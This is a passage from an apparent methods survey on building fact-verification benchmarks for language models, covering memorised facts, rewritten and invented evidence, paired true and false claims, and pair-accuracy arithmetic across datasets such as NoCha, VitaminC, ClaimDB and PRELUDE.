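1. **Detect a leak.** A model answers the question without the text, then answers a reworded question and a contradictory one with the text. The procedure flags the item if the model is right without the text, wrong on the reworded question, or gives the original answer to the contradictory one.
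2. **Find the passage that matters.** A reasoning model answers a reworded question and explains how. The procedure looks for the passages most similar to the question, answer and explanation combined, and checks that the model can answer from those passages alone. If it can't, the search starts again.
3. **Rewrite the passage.** A language model writes several versions that contradict the original, and the procedure keeps the one with the highest score.

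The score in the last step uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model:

score = perplexity of the question alone − perplexity of the question after the new passage

Fang and colleagues interpret a high score as a strong contradiction of what the model knows. But the score is high when the passage makes the question more predictable, so passages that fit the question seem to score higher whether or not they contradict anything. The detection step is also flawed, since a model can fail on a reworded question simply because it is sensitive to wording.

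The procedure rewrote between 61% and 81% of the items in each benchmark. On HotpotQA, where it rewrote 71%, GPT-4o's share of exactly correct answers fell from 0.69 to 0.45, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 0.72 to 0.42.

A rough calculation shows how much of this drop the loss of memory could explain. GPT-4o had answered 0.41 of the HotpotQA questions without any text. If it also got those right with the text, it answered another 0.28 out of the remaining 0.59 by reading, a success rate of 0.47. Without any help from memory, it should score about 0.47 overall, which is close to the 0.45 it got. For DeepSeek-V3, the same calculation predicts 0.54, well above the actual 0.42. (It assumes that the remembered questions are no easier to answer from the text than the others.)

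DeepSeek-V3's score probably fell partly for reasons other than being unable to answer from memory. The rewriting may have broken some items, for instance by leaving the original fact in another part of a long text. It also seems to have made some items easier, since Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.23 to 0.33 on MuSiQue, another of the benchmarks. Having people answer a sample of the rewritten items would expose such problems.

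Choosing the rewrite by its score also added little. The average for ten models on HotpotQA fell from 0.60 to 0.45 when Fang and colleagues used a random alternative answer, and to 0.41 with their full method.

To build *CoverBench*, Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues (2024) altered nine older datasets without changing the facts. They turned questions and answers into statements, used language models' wrong answers as false claims, and converted tables to a randomly chosen format. From about 7,000 candidates, they selected 733 claims, favouring those that two small models judged wrongly without the evidence and those on which the models disagreed. The best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached a macro-F1 of 68.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

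The new formats make test items harder to recognise, but a model that remembers the underlying facts can still use them. Selecting claims that models get wrong without evidence addresses this problem, but only for models that know about as much as the two used for the selection. It also inflates the evidence gain of those two models, because it picks claims on which they guessed badly. Jacovi and colleagues say they can't rule out contamination and advise against relying on the scores for critical decisions about models whose training data are unknown.

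Converting the yes-or-no questions of PubMedQA, a biomedical dataset, into statements also created an artefact, in which negation predicted that the evidence did not support the claim. Jacovi and colleagues report that the selection step removed this pattern. Anyone who alters claims automatically should rerun the claim-only baseline afterwards.

### When the evidence contradicts what a model knows

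The main objection to rewriting facts is that it also tests whether a model will set its beliefs aside. A model may understand that, according to the evidence, Carradine was not in the cast of *Kung Fu*, but still answer "refuted" because it doesn't believe the evidence. The benchmark would count this as a failure to verify the claim.

In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) had seven models judge real fact-checked claims repeatedly without evidence. They then gave the models evidence that GPT-4o had altered to contradict the truth, with a prompt that allowed them to use their own knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 kept the correct verdict on 71.7% of the claims it had judged correctly every time without evidence, while Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters did so on 30.0% of the claims it had always judged correctly.

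Sun and colleagues count keeping the true verdict as a success. A benchmark with rewritten facts would count it as a failure, so DeepSeek-V3 would score 28.3% on those claims and the Llama model 70.0%. This would reverse the ranking of all seven models. A strict instruction to use only the evidence would probably change these scores, perhaps by different amounts for different models.

Models that had been consistently wrong about a claim corrected their answers only 25% to 44% of the time when shown the genuine evidence.

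The effect depends on the task. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared how well models turn true, false and fictional data into prose. Another language model rated the texts from 1 to 5, and those based on false data scored only 0.05 points lower than those based on true data. With a different judge, the effect was three to four times as large. The researchers chose Czech and Slovak topics because models are less likely to have memorized facts about them, which left less for the false data to contradict. Writing up data also doesn't require assessing whether the data are true.

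Invented entities avoid most of this conflict because a model's training data contains no facts about them, such as whether Ines Corvall appeared in *The Salt Ferry*. Tighidet and colleagues found evidence for this when they gradually replaced the names and numbers in their articles. Accuracy fell as the share of replacements rose towards half, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. A fully changed article contains little that conflicts with what a model learned in training, unlike a half-changed one, which attaches false facts to real people.

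The results of Sun and colleagues are more mixed. They also tested claims about events after the models' training, all of which the models had wrongly rejected when given no evidence. Of the claims it had consistently got wrong, the Llama model accepted the evidence for 94.8% of those about new events but only 30.8% of the older ones. Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern, accepting the evidence for 24.4% of the new-event claims and 42.8% of the older ones. The new-event claims were all true, so a model that answered "supported" whenever it saw evidence would have scored 100% on them.

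Invented facts need to be plausible as well as new, because even an invented world can conflict with general knowledge. One of Fang and colleagues' illustrations changes "Dubai" to "Mars", and a careful reader would doubt the result no matter whom the text was about.

A benchmark builder can measure the effect of a conflict between memory and evidence by giving each item a real, a rewritten and an invented version. Suppose a model scores 92% on the real versions, 75% on the rewritten ones and 90% on the invented ones. The model can evidently check claims against evidence, and the 15-point difference between the invented and rewritten versions is a reasonable estimate of how much the conflict lowers the model's score.

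Whether lower accuracy on altered evidence should count against a model depends on the intended use. A system that checks claims against a contract has to follow the contract, even if its terms are unusual, but a fact-checker who receives a forged document ought to be suspicious. Evaluators should therefore report scores on altered and unaltered evidence separately, and a benchmark that measures whether models can judge what is true in the real world shouldn't use altered evidence.

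### Wholly invented worlds

SynthWorlds renames real people and places but keeps the relationships between them. RIKER, the method Roig (2025) presents in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, instead fills a database with made-up people, companies, dates and amounts, then uses templates to turn the records into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The documents all draw on the same records, so a sales agent who closes a lease can also appear in a staff evaluation. The correct answers come from the database, so nobody has to annotate the documents.

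RIKER uses questions, but the same database could generate claims. A record that Ines Corvall acted in *The Salt Ferry* gives a true claim, and changing one field gives a false one. The builder can also be certain that a claim lacks evidence, which is hard to establish on the open web. For claims about the cast, the builder would also need to decide whether the cast list is complete, because an actor's absence from an incomplete list doesn't refute the claim.

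Roig's results show that questions about invented documents can still be hard. When the documents totaled about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the best of 33 models answered 94.7% of the questions correctly. At 128,000 tokens, the best score was 88.5%, and that model got 94.0% of the single-document questions right but only 80.8% of those that combined several documents. Some questions were about people who did not appear in the documents. In the shorter test, GLM-4.5 never made up an answer to these, while Granite-4-Tiny did so 93.2% of the time.

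A builder can also generate a new world whenever the old one might have leaked into training data. This protects against contamination by the test items as well as by known facts. Roig tested four models on four worlds, and the accuracy of the best ones varied by less than 2% between worlds. Scores from different worlds should therefore be easier to compare than scores from different editions of a benchmark that collects recent news.

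Invented worlds also make the claim-only baseline easier to interpret. No model can have memorized facts about Ines Corvall, so any accuracy above the majority baseline must come from the wording or from general ideas of what is plausible.

Documents made from templates are less realistic because they state each fact clearly, whereas real evidence can be vague, incomplete or contradictory. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) addresses part of this problem. Of its 500 fictional worlds, 80 express the same kinds of records in more natural prose, so a builder who followed this design could test whether writing style affects scores. More natural prose doesn't by itself supply the half-truths and missing context for which AVeriTeC has a fourth label.

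Roig says that success on RIKER doesn't guarantee success on real documents, but that a system that fails on RIKER will also fail on real documents. The second claim is doubtful for public topics, because familiar names helped all nine models that Tighidet and colleagues tested. It is more convincing for private documents, which are as unfamiliar to a model as invented ones.

There is good evidence that high scores on artificial texts may not carry over to real ones. GPT-4-Turbo scored 81.2% on RULER, a synthetic test of long documents, but Karpinska and colleagues found that it judged both claims correctly in only 40.2% of their pairs about novels, where guessing would give 25%. The tasks differ in more than realism, so the comparison can't show how much realism matters. A benchmark builder can test this more directly by running the same models on a small set of recent real claims of similar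 difficulty and checking whether the models rank in roughly the same order.

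## Pairing true and false claims

Testing a model on both the original evidence and a rewritten version that reverses the correct verdict reveals more than testing it on the rewritten version alone. A model that ignores the evidence will give the same verdict both times and be wrong once. The symmetric test set that Schuster and colleagues made from FEVER in 2019 works this way.

### One claim with opposing evidence

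They began with a FEVER claim and its evidence, then wrote a new claim and new evidence that have the same relation to each other but state contrary facts. Combining the old and new sentences gives four items, with the evidence paraphrased:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | He was the Lakers' point guard for 13 seasons | Refuted |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | His only team was the Giants | Supported |
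| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | He was the Lakers' point guard for 13 seasons | Supported |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | His only team was the Giants | Refuted |

A model that relies on the phrase "did not" in a claim, or on what it has memorized about Johnson's career, gives each claim the same verdict whichever passage accompanies it, so it scores 50%. A model given only the evidence does no better, because each passage supports one claim and refutes the other.

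The full set has 956 items, made from 239 FEVER originals. Two people labelled 285 of them and agreed with the intended verdicts 94% of the time. NSMN, the leading system from the FEVER competition, scored 81.8% on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims but 58.7% on the new items.

NSMN's score of 58.7% is well above the 33% it would have got by ignoring the evidence. The researchers had chosen originals that NSMN labelled correctly. A system that gets the original item right without using the evidence must get the same claim wrong with the new evidence, and it gets one of the two items with the new claim right, so it is right on one in three of the new items. NSMN was evidently using the evidence some of the time, though much less than its FEVER score suggested.

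Choosing the originals this way also made the test harder for NSMN, because wherever a cue in the claim had helped it, the new evidence made that cue misleading. But scores fell about as far for two other classifiers that were not used in the selection. BERT dropped from 86.2% to 58.3%, and ESIM, an older design, dropped from 80.8% to 55.9%.

Writing contrary evidence by hand is slow, but Wikipedia's editors produce something similar every day when they revise facts. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, collected over 100,000 edits that changed a fact and had annotators write claims about them. One edit raised the sales figure for Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The older sentence supports the claim that Prius sold less than 5 million units, and the newer one refutes it. Where possible, the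 annotators also wrote a second claim that the older sentence refutes and the newer one supports. The VitaminC dataset, which also includes items made by rewriting FEVER evidence, has over 400,000 claim-evidence pairs.

A model trained only on FEVER changed its verdict in just 56% of the cases where the evidence changed from supporting the claim to refuting it, or vice versa. Adding VitaminC to its training raised this to 86%. A model can change its verdict and be wrong both times, so these figures are upper limits on how often it was right with both passages.

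VitaminC is still useful for testing current models. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) selected 5,227 cases in which the two passages differ only in a number. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, judged the claim correctly with both passages in 84.25% of them. A version they had trained further on claims with altered numbers did so in only 54.45%, although it correctly rejected 97.7% of the true claims they had made false by altering the numbers.

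The extra training had apparently taught the model to check whether two numbers were roughly equal. For example, it accepted $24.9 million as support for a claim of more than $25 million. This shortcut had worked in training, where altering a number usually moved the claim away from the evidence. The reported error rates imply that the trained model gave both passages the same verdict in about 45% of cases, compared with 14% for the untrained model. A benchmark that varies only the claims could miss this weakness, so builders should also vary the evidence where they can.

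### Two claims about one novel

A whole novel is hard to rewrite, but a benchmark builder can leave the book unchanged and vary the claim. Karpinska and colleagues did this in 2024 with NoCha ("a novel challenge"), a benchmark of 1,001 minimal pairs. Each pair has a true and a false claim about the same matter, which differ only in the detail that makes one false. The pairs cover 67 books, 63 published in 2023 or 2024 and four classics. The evidence for each claim is the entire book, about 98,500 words on average.

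Reading a novel takes eight to ten hours, so the researchers looked for people who had already read recent ones and let them choose the books. The 23 annotators wrote a true statement about the events or characters, then a false one, and explained the difference. About 30% of the pairs include one claim generated by a language model. The researchers asked for false claims that were partly true, and warned that swapping in a random name would not make a claim hard. Two of the researchers reviewed every pair. Seeing the true claim beside the false one made it easier to notice when a "false" claim was arguably true. The dataset cost $3,330 in total.

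One pair on the NoCha project page is about Robert Jackson Bennett's fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills as an Apoth, can't work out what type of portal the "reagents key" found in Rona's wooden chest opens. The false claim is that her skills let her work it out. The annotator explains that she fails because the object is a cure for dappleglass poisoning, not a key.

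One of the models rejected the true claim, and its explanation was that the key had not come from Rona's chest. It correctly answered "false" to the false claim, but without objecting to the chest. If each claim were scored separately, the model would earn a point for that second answer. NoCha gives credit only when a model judges both claims correctly, and a model's pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which it does so.

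To see how people would do, the researchers asked other readers of six of the books to judge 152 single claims. The readers agreed with the intended label on 148, or 97.4%. The paper reports that they judged 72 of 76 whole pairs correctly, or 94.7%, but it describes only two disputed pairs, which would make the number correct 74. One of those disputes arose because the original annotator had confused *The Great Gatsby* with a film of it.

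GPT-4o did best of the eleven models, getting 344 (55.8%) of the 617 pairs whose books fit within its input limit right. Claude 3 Opus followed with 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 48.1%. Part of the difficulty was combining information from across a book. On a sample of pairs, the commercial models averaged 59.8% on those that needed only one or two sentences of evidence and 41.6% on those that required considering the whole book.

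Longer input also reduced accuracy. On 69 pairs about short stories, Claude 3 Opus got 63.8% right when given only the relevant story, but 37.7% when given the whole collection.

In February 2025, *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) gave the leading score as 67.4%, by OpenAI's o1-preview. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are now of historical interest, but they still help in working out what pair accuracy measures.

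### The arithmetic of pair accuracy

A model that always answers "true" gets 50% of the claims right and none of the pairs. A model that tosses a coin for each claim also gets 50% of the claims right, but it gets both claims right in a quarter of the pairs:

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

GPT-4o was right on 77.5% of the true claims and 75.9% of the false ones. If its errors on the two claims in a pair were unrelated, its pair accuracy would be:

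0.775 × 0.759 = 0.588

The actual figure, 55.8%, is three points lower because GPT-4o rarely got both claims in a pair wrong. According to the published counts, it labelled 478 true claims and 468 false claims correctly, and got both claims right in 344 pairs. It was therefore right only about the true claim in 134 pairs, right only about the false claim in 124, and wrong about both in 15.

A model that is right only about the true claim has answered "true" to both claims. The following table shows the same calculation for some of the other models, as percentages of the pairs tested. It assumes that every wrong answer was the opposite verdict and not a missing one.

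| Model | Both right | "True" to both | "False" to both | Both wrong | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8 | 21.7 | 20.1 | 2.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4 | 32.8 | 15.3 | 2.6 | 46.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0 | 14.3 | 42.5 | 2.2 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 40.2 | 17.0 | 38.6 | 4.2 | 36.0 |
| Command R, simple prompt | 22.5 | 51.9 | 21.8 | 3.8 | 18.7 |
| Coin tosses | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

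GPT-4o gave the same verdict to both claims in 42% of the pairs, although exactly one claim in each pair is true. If its errors on the two claims were unrelated, it would have been wrong about both in roughly 34 pairs instead of 15, and a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. The most natural explanation is that GPT-4o often missed the detail that separates the two claims and based its verdicts on what they have in common.

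Differences in difficulty between pairs would have had the opposite effect. If some pairs are easy and others hard, a model should be right about both claims, or wrong about both, more often than if its errors were unrelated. The tendency to give both claims the same verdict must have been strong enough to outweigh this.

The last column is k, the estimate from the correction for guessing, which is the sum of a model's accuracies on true and false claims minus 1. It has a simple meaning here. Adding the two accuracies counts each pair with both claims right twice and each pair with one claim right once. Subtracting 1 takes every pair away once. What remains is:

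k = share of pairs with both right − share with both wrong

For GPT-4o, k is 344 − 15 = 329 pairs out of 617, or 53.3%. The models were seldom wrong about both claims in a pair, so their pair accuracies are only slightly higher than k.

GPT-4o's 76.7% accuracy on single claims is not misleading if readers remember that guessing gets 50%, though Karpinska's team calls it misleading, because the accuracies on true and false claims already contain most of the information in the pair score. Pairing adds a direct count of how often a model contradicts itself by giving both claims the same verdict. It also ensures that the true and false claims cover the same subjects, so a model can't gain by learning which subjects tend to have false claims.

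A model can score below the 25% baseline on pairs and still beat chance on single claims. All the open models scored below that baseline, and the paper concludes that none of them performed above chance. Yet Command R, with the simpler of two prompts, labelled 59.3% of single claims correctly, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Random guessing does better on pairs only because its answers vary, so it gets both claims right in a quarter of pairs and both wrong in another quarter. A model that gives both claims the same label whenever it is unsure gets exactly one right in each of those pairs. Anyone reporting pair accuracy should therefore also report how often the model was wrong about both claims.

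### Pairs written by a language model

NoCha's claims cost about $1.70 each and required people who had read the books. Pham and colleagues tried to automate the work with CLIPPER, using 479 out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. When they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a whole book and asked for pairs of claims, only 26.9% of the claims they checked were free of errors. Many came with explanations that cited the wrong chapters, and some of the claims meant to be false were true.

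Results improved when language models first shortened each book to a summary and an outline of every chapter. Claude then picked out related events from the outlines, wrote a true claim about them, and changed one detail to make a false one. Further steps removed duplicates and checked the claims against the outlines. Of 66 finished claims, 83.3% had no errors. Each claim cost about five cents.

Training on these pairs helped small models a great deal on similar ones. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters went from getting 27.9% of the test pairs right to 76.0%, on books it had not been trained on. On NoCha it improved only from 16.5% to 32.2%. Pham and colleagues think the gain was smaller there because human readers ask about small details, which outlines leave out. Pairs generated from outlines probably test a narrower skill than NoCha does.

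Pairing also makes labelling errors more damaging, because one wrong label makes the whole pair faulty. Six of the 66 claims, or 9.1%, were invalid. At that rate, 9% of the pairs in the test set would be faulty if invalid claims always occurred together, and 18% if they never did. The trained model's 76.0% may be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks, although 66 claims are too few for a firm estimate.

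To test whether the models had memorised these old books, the researchers gave them each claim with only the book's title and author. All three original models scored 0.0% on pairs, compared with 33% to 51% when they had the text, and the paper concludes that memorisation doesn't affect performance. But random guessing would have scored 25%. A score of zero suggests that the models gave every claim the same answer or declined to answer. If so, the prompt didn't elicit whatever they had memorised.

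As Karpinska's team points out, a model that fails such a test may still benefit from remembering the book once it has the text.

Pham and colleagues also removed the title and author to test whether models could infer the labels from the wording alone. The trained models scored between 13.8% and 25.2%, which they treat as close to random guessing. Comparing these scores with 25% is again unreliable, because a model could score 23% by recognising the style of the false claim in 23% of the pairs and giving the same verdict to both claims in the rest. Separate accuracies on true and false claims would distinguish this from random guessing.

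### What a correct pair leaves open

Pairing two claims with the same evidence does not stop a model from answering from memory. If a benchmark used the two claims about Magic Johnson with only the original passage, a model that remembered his years with the Lakers would get both right. So would a model that answered "refuted" only when the claim contained "did not". Both models would fail if the passage about the Giants replaced the original. When the evidence is short enough to rewrite, the builder should therefore use all four combinations of claim and passage, and give credit only when the model gets all four right. A model that guessed at random between the two labels would then get credit one time in sixteen.

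NoCha has to rely on its novels being new instead. Its four classics provide a small check on whether memory helps. *The Great Gatsby* was the only classic that fit within GPT-4o's input limit, and the model got 11 of its 15 pairs right (73.3%), compared with 55.3% for the other books. GPT-4-Turbo got 10 right (66.7%), compared with 39.5% for the other books. But Claude 3 Opus did about equally well on classics and newer books, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse on the classics (22.9% against 42.0%). Scores also don't differ consistently between books from 2023, which some models might have seen in training, and those from 2024. These samples are too small to show how much memory contributed.

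A model can also benefit from general knowledge without remembering a particular book. The six commercial models averaged 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on speculative fiction, which includes fantasy and science fiction. Karpinska's team suggests that models can draw on what they know about the real world when a story is set there, whereas an invented world has rules found only in the book.

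The researchers name two other possible reasons. Hard claims may be easier to write for some kinds of books than others, and the speculative novels were the longest. Length can't explain the whole pattern, since the historical books were longer than the contemporary ones and the models still did better on them. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by only 0.1 points.)

The historical group also contains only 67 pairs, and the counts for the different models suggest that 45 of them come from *Little Women*, *Anne of Green Gables* and *The Great Gatsby*, which were almost certainly in the training data. Models that remember those books could therefore appear to be using general knowledge. Without *Gatsby*, GPT-4o still got 15 of 22 historical pairs right (68%), compared with 59% for contemporary fiction. This is consistent with general knowledge helping, but 22 pairs are too few to establish it.

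Correct verdicts can also come with incorrect reasons. NoCha's main prompt asks for an explanation before the verdict, and three of the researchers checked the explanations for seven books they had read. They looked at 293 correct verdicts from five models:

| Model | Correct verdicts checked | Wrong explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 77 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46 | 28.3 |
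| GPT-4-Turbo | 60 | 45.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41 | 65.9 |

Pairing each false claim with a true version should catch some cases where a model rejects a false claim for the wrong reason. One false claim about Nora Roberts's *Inheritance* says Owen is Trey's cousin, when he is Sonya's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted the mistaken relationship and rejected the claim on the grounds that Owen wasn't really trying to solve the book's mystery. If the true version also has Owen helping to solve the mystery, the same objection would lead the model to reject it too, and the model would get no credit for the pair.

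A model could make other errors in its explanations and still judge both claims in a pair correctly. For example, Claude 3 Opus correctly accepted a claim that a character in *Assassin Eighteen* admits to having had the same dream as another character. It quoted the right admission but said it came after a rescue that actually happens much later in the book. The researchers checked explanations for single claims, so their percentages don't show how many wrong explanations occurred in pairs that earned full credit.

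## Catching right verdicts reached by wrong reasoning

With only two or three verdicts to choose from, faulty reasoning often leads to the correct one, as NoCha's audit of explanations showed. Benchmark builders can write items on which a known faulty method gives the wrong verdict. This avoids grading explanations, but it catches only the faults the builders thought of. Alternatively, they can grade the reasons along with the verdict, which can catch any fault but takes more work and relies on the graders' judgment.

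### Checking only the most prominent condition

Liu and colleagues describe a shortcut they call salient-constraint checking. The model checks only the most prominent part of a claim, meaning the part that the evidence addresses most directly, and accepts the whole claim if that part is right.

One of their examples is a clinical trial for HER2-positive breast cancer, in which the tumour has too much of the protein HER2. The trial admits only Japanese women with a tumour larger than 2 cm. A claim about who can join might therefore assert three conditions: the cancer type, the tumour size and the patient's background. The table shows what happens if a model checks only the tumour size.

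| Claim | Cancer type | Tumour size | Background | Correct verdict | Verdict from tumour size alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Right | Right | Right | Accept | Accept |
| False, ordinary kind | Right | Wrong (over 5 cm) | Right | Reject | Reject |
| False, new kind | Right | Right | Wrong (any background) | Reject | Accept |

To produce false claims of the new kind, Liu and colleagues started with true claims from the scientific datasets NLI4CT (clinical trials), SciTab (tables) and SciVer (charts). For each claim, GPT-5-mini listed five facts stated directly in the evidence, three statements about how those facts relate, and three conclusions. It then changed one of the six relations or conclusions, left the facts alone, and wrote a false claim based on the change. One of the researchers checked the 685 resulting claims and kept 583.

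GPT-5-mini's instructions ruled out claims that a single sentence could refute. The breast cancer example breaks this rule, because the line "only Japanese women are eligible" refutes the claim by itself. The new claims therefore seem to test two abilities, checking every condition and combining separate pieces of evidence. A wrong verdict doesn't show which one failed.

### How models did on the new claims

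All eight commercial models rejected a smaller share of the new false claims than of the ordinary ones on every dataset. The drops ranged from 5.4 to 14.2 percentage points on NLI4CT, from 2.0 to 15.0 on SciTab and from 4.8 to 26.7 on SciVer. With about 200 claims in each group, a drop of less than 5 points could be due to chance, but most were larger.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears much more robust than Gemini 3.0 Flash, but it also rejected more of the true claims, so it may be more inclined to reject any claim. To account for this, the last two columns show k, the estimate corrected for guessing, as a percentage.

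| Dataset | Model | True claims (%) | Ordinary false (%) | New false (%) | k, ordinary | k, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI4CT | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1 | 86.6 | 73.9 | 72.7 | 60.0 |
| NLI4CT | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 86.2 | 67.3 | 61.9 |
| SciTab | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 87.0 | 89.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 61.0 |
| SciTab | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.0 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 67.5 | 64.5 |
| SciVer | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 75.6 | 87.3 | 60.6 | 62.9 | 36.2 |
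| SciVer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6 | 94.8 | 83.1 | 47.4 | 35.7 |

Gemini leads by 5 to 16 points of k on the ordinary false claims. On the new ones, where the error is somewhere less obvious, the two models are within 4 points of each other on every dataset.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that the two models differ mainly in how readily they reject claims. When the researchers told Gemini to accept a claim only if every part had explicit support, it rejected more of the new false claims but also more of the true ones. Telling it to split each claim into parts and check them one by one had the same drawback, as did training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on claims of this kind.

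They also tested whether models were simply failing to find the relevant facts. Listing the facts separately alongside the evidence brought no consistent improvement. Explaining how the facts relate did help. Adding the conclusions brought scores close to the maximum on NLI4CT and SciTab, which is unsurprising because the conclusions nearly give the answer away. The models therefore seem to have more trouble putting the facts together than finding them.

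Skipped conditions may not explain the whole drop, because models also accepted more of the *true* claims when these had the same complex structure. Something about these claims may make models more likely to accept them, true or false. Length is probably not the cause, since rewriting ordinary false claims in a longer and more formal style barely changed the scores. A benchmark builder who adds false claims with hidden errors should also add equally complex true claims, so that a model can't do well by rejecting anything complicated.

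### What existing datasets ask of a model

Rao and Callison-Burch studied which kinds of reasoning existing benchmarks require. They used LLM-AggreFact, a collection of nine claim verification datasets, and had GPT-4o-mini give its reasoning and a verdict for 30,400 items. They kept the 24,100 reasoning traces whose verdict matched the dataset's label, then read 1,000 of them to identify the main strategies.

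By far the most common strategy was direct extraction, or finding a passage that states or contradicts the claim. For example, the claim "Proper clean-up prior to insertion of the vaginoscope is essential" appeared word for word in its document. Combining information from several places was much rarer overall, though about half the cases in the AggreFact-CNN dataset required it. Step-by-step checking was rarer still, making up only about 0.9% of cases even in RAGTruth, the dataset where it was most common.

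All the traces came from one model, and another model might have settled the same items differently. Rao and Callison-Burch also discarded the 21% of items on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, and these probably included many of the items that needed more than matching. They count 27,988 cases of direct extraction, which is more than the number of traces, so readers can't tell what share of the items these cases represent. The general finding is still plausible, because a benchmark builder who writes claims from individual sentences will mostly get claims that individual sentences can settle.

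The faulty methods worth testing for depend on the subject. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model on the traces and sorted its mistakes by type. On general claims, it most often accepted a claim because it shared words with the document. On scientific claims, 41% of its errors came from being too cautious. For example, it rejected a claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document did not mention the number of genomes. On mathematical claims, 43% of its errors were in arithmetic. Before writing items to catch a faulty method, a builder should therefore run a few models on a draft of the benchmark to see which mistakes they make.

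### Verdicts that a model has to compute

A builder can rule out direct extraction by writing claims that no single passage or record can settle. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 53,368 claims about 80 real databases. The average claim comes with 11 tables and 4.6 million records, or about 110 million tokens. No current model can read that much at once, so a model has to write database queries and judge the claim from the results.

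The researchers began with BIRD, a collection of questions paired with correct database queries. They kept only queries that draw on large parts of a database, for example by averaging, ranking or joining at least three tables. They ran each query to get the answer, and GPT-5 used the question and answer to write claims. For example, the answer to a question about which California cities have the lowest school enrolment is a list of five, including Coulterville and Pinecrest. From this, GPT-5 wrote the false claim that the three lowest are Lee Vining, Trona and Keeler. Three other language models then reviewed every claim, and the researchers removed the roughly 14% that drew at least one objection.

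GPT-5-mini was the most accurate of the 30 models tested, scoring 82.7% on a test set balanced between supported, refuted and "not enough info" claims. Without access to the database, it scored 36.7%, where guessing would give 33.3%. The evidence therefore added 46 points, much more than it added on FEVEROUS, HoVer or ClimateFEVER.

Theologitis and colleagues took the low score as a sign that models can't solve ClaimDB from memory. But they tested only this one small model, and its macro-F1 was 0.253, lower than the 0.333 expected from random guessing. That suggests it gave the same verdict most of the time. If that verdict was "not enough info", the score may understate how much the model could answer from memory. It would be more informative to remove that option and require a best guess between the other two verdicts, preferably with a larger model as well.

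A model that has to compute its verdict can still get it right by accident. Suppose it writes a faulty query for the claim about Lee Vining, Trona and Keeler, and the query returns the wrong cities. Those cities probably won't match the claim, so the model will correctly answer "refuted". False claims are more prone to this because almost any wrong result contradicts them, while confirming a true claim usually requires the right result.

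The published figures fit this explanation. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the refuted claims but only 75% of the supported ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 95% and 80%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 93% and 80%. A general bias towards "refuted" could produce the same pattern. In either case, a correct "refuted" label is weaker evidence that the query was correct than a correct "supported" label.

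Right verdicts reached by wrong reasoning are easy to check for in ClaimDB, because every supported or refuted claim comes from a question with a known answer. A builder could require the model to return the result it calculated, such as a list of cities, and give credit only if both the result and the verdict are right. A program could do most of this grading. Recording whether a query runs without an error is not enough, since 99% of Claude Haiku 4.5's queries ran successfully but its accuracy was 80.9%.

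### New backstories for old books

When the evidence is a novel, there is usually no stored result to compare with, so people have to judge the model's reasons. In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this for a small set of claims. Each claim is a short backstory about a character, set before the novel begins, and the model has to say whether the backstory is consistent with the book or contradicts it.

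The benchmark has 795 backstories for characters in 13 books, including *The Count of Monte Cristo*, *Rebecca* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o wrote them, with instructions not to contradict the novel. Four people who had read the books several times then judged whether each backstory contradicted its novel, spending about ten minutes on each. They found 434 consistent and 361 contradictory. The false claims are unintended mistakes by the two models rather than true statements with one detail changed, so they are less likely to share a single prominent error.

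Two backstories about the priest Faria in *The Count of Monte Cristo* illustrate the task. In one, he enters the University of Bologna at 12 and deciphers an alchemist's manuscript. The annotators called this consistent because the novel doesn't describe his education and presents him as a learned man. In the other, he travels to Goa as a Jesuit and becomes an expert on poisons by studying an Indian medical text. The annotators called this contradictory because he never shows such expertise in the book. Yu and colleagues estimate that 88% of the backstories require evidence from more than one part of the story.

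They also compared models with three new human readers on 100 selected backstories, and graded some systems' reasons by hand. Reasoning accuracy is the share of items on which both the verdict and the reasons are correct.

| System | Source | Correct verdicts (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Memory only | 68.7 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Memory only | 65.0 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Retrieved passages | 63.3 | Not graded |
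| DeepSeek-R1 | Retrieved passages | 66.0 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Retrieved passages | 66.3 | 47 |
| Qwen3-235B | Retrieved passages | 64.0 | 45 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Web search | 63 | 51 |
| People | The book | 82 | 79 |

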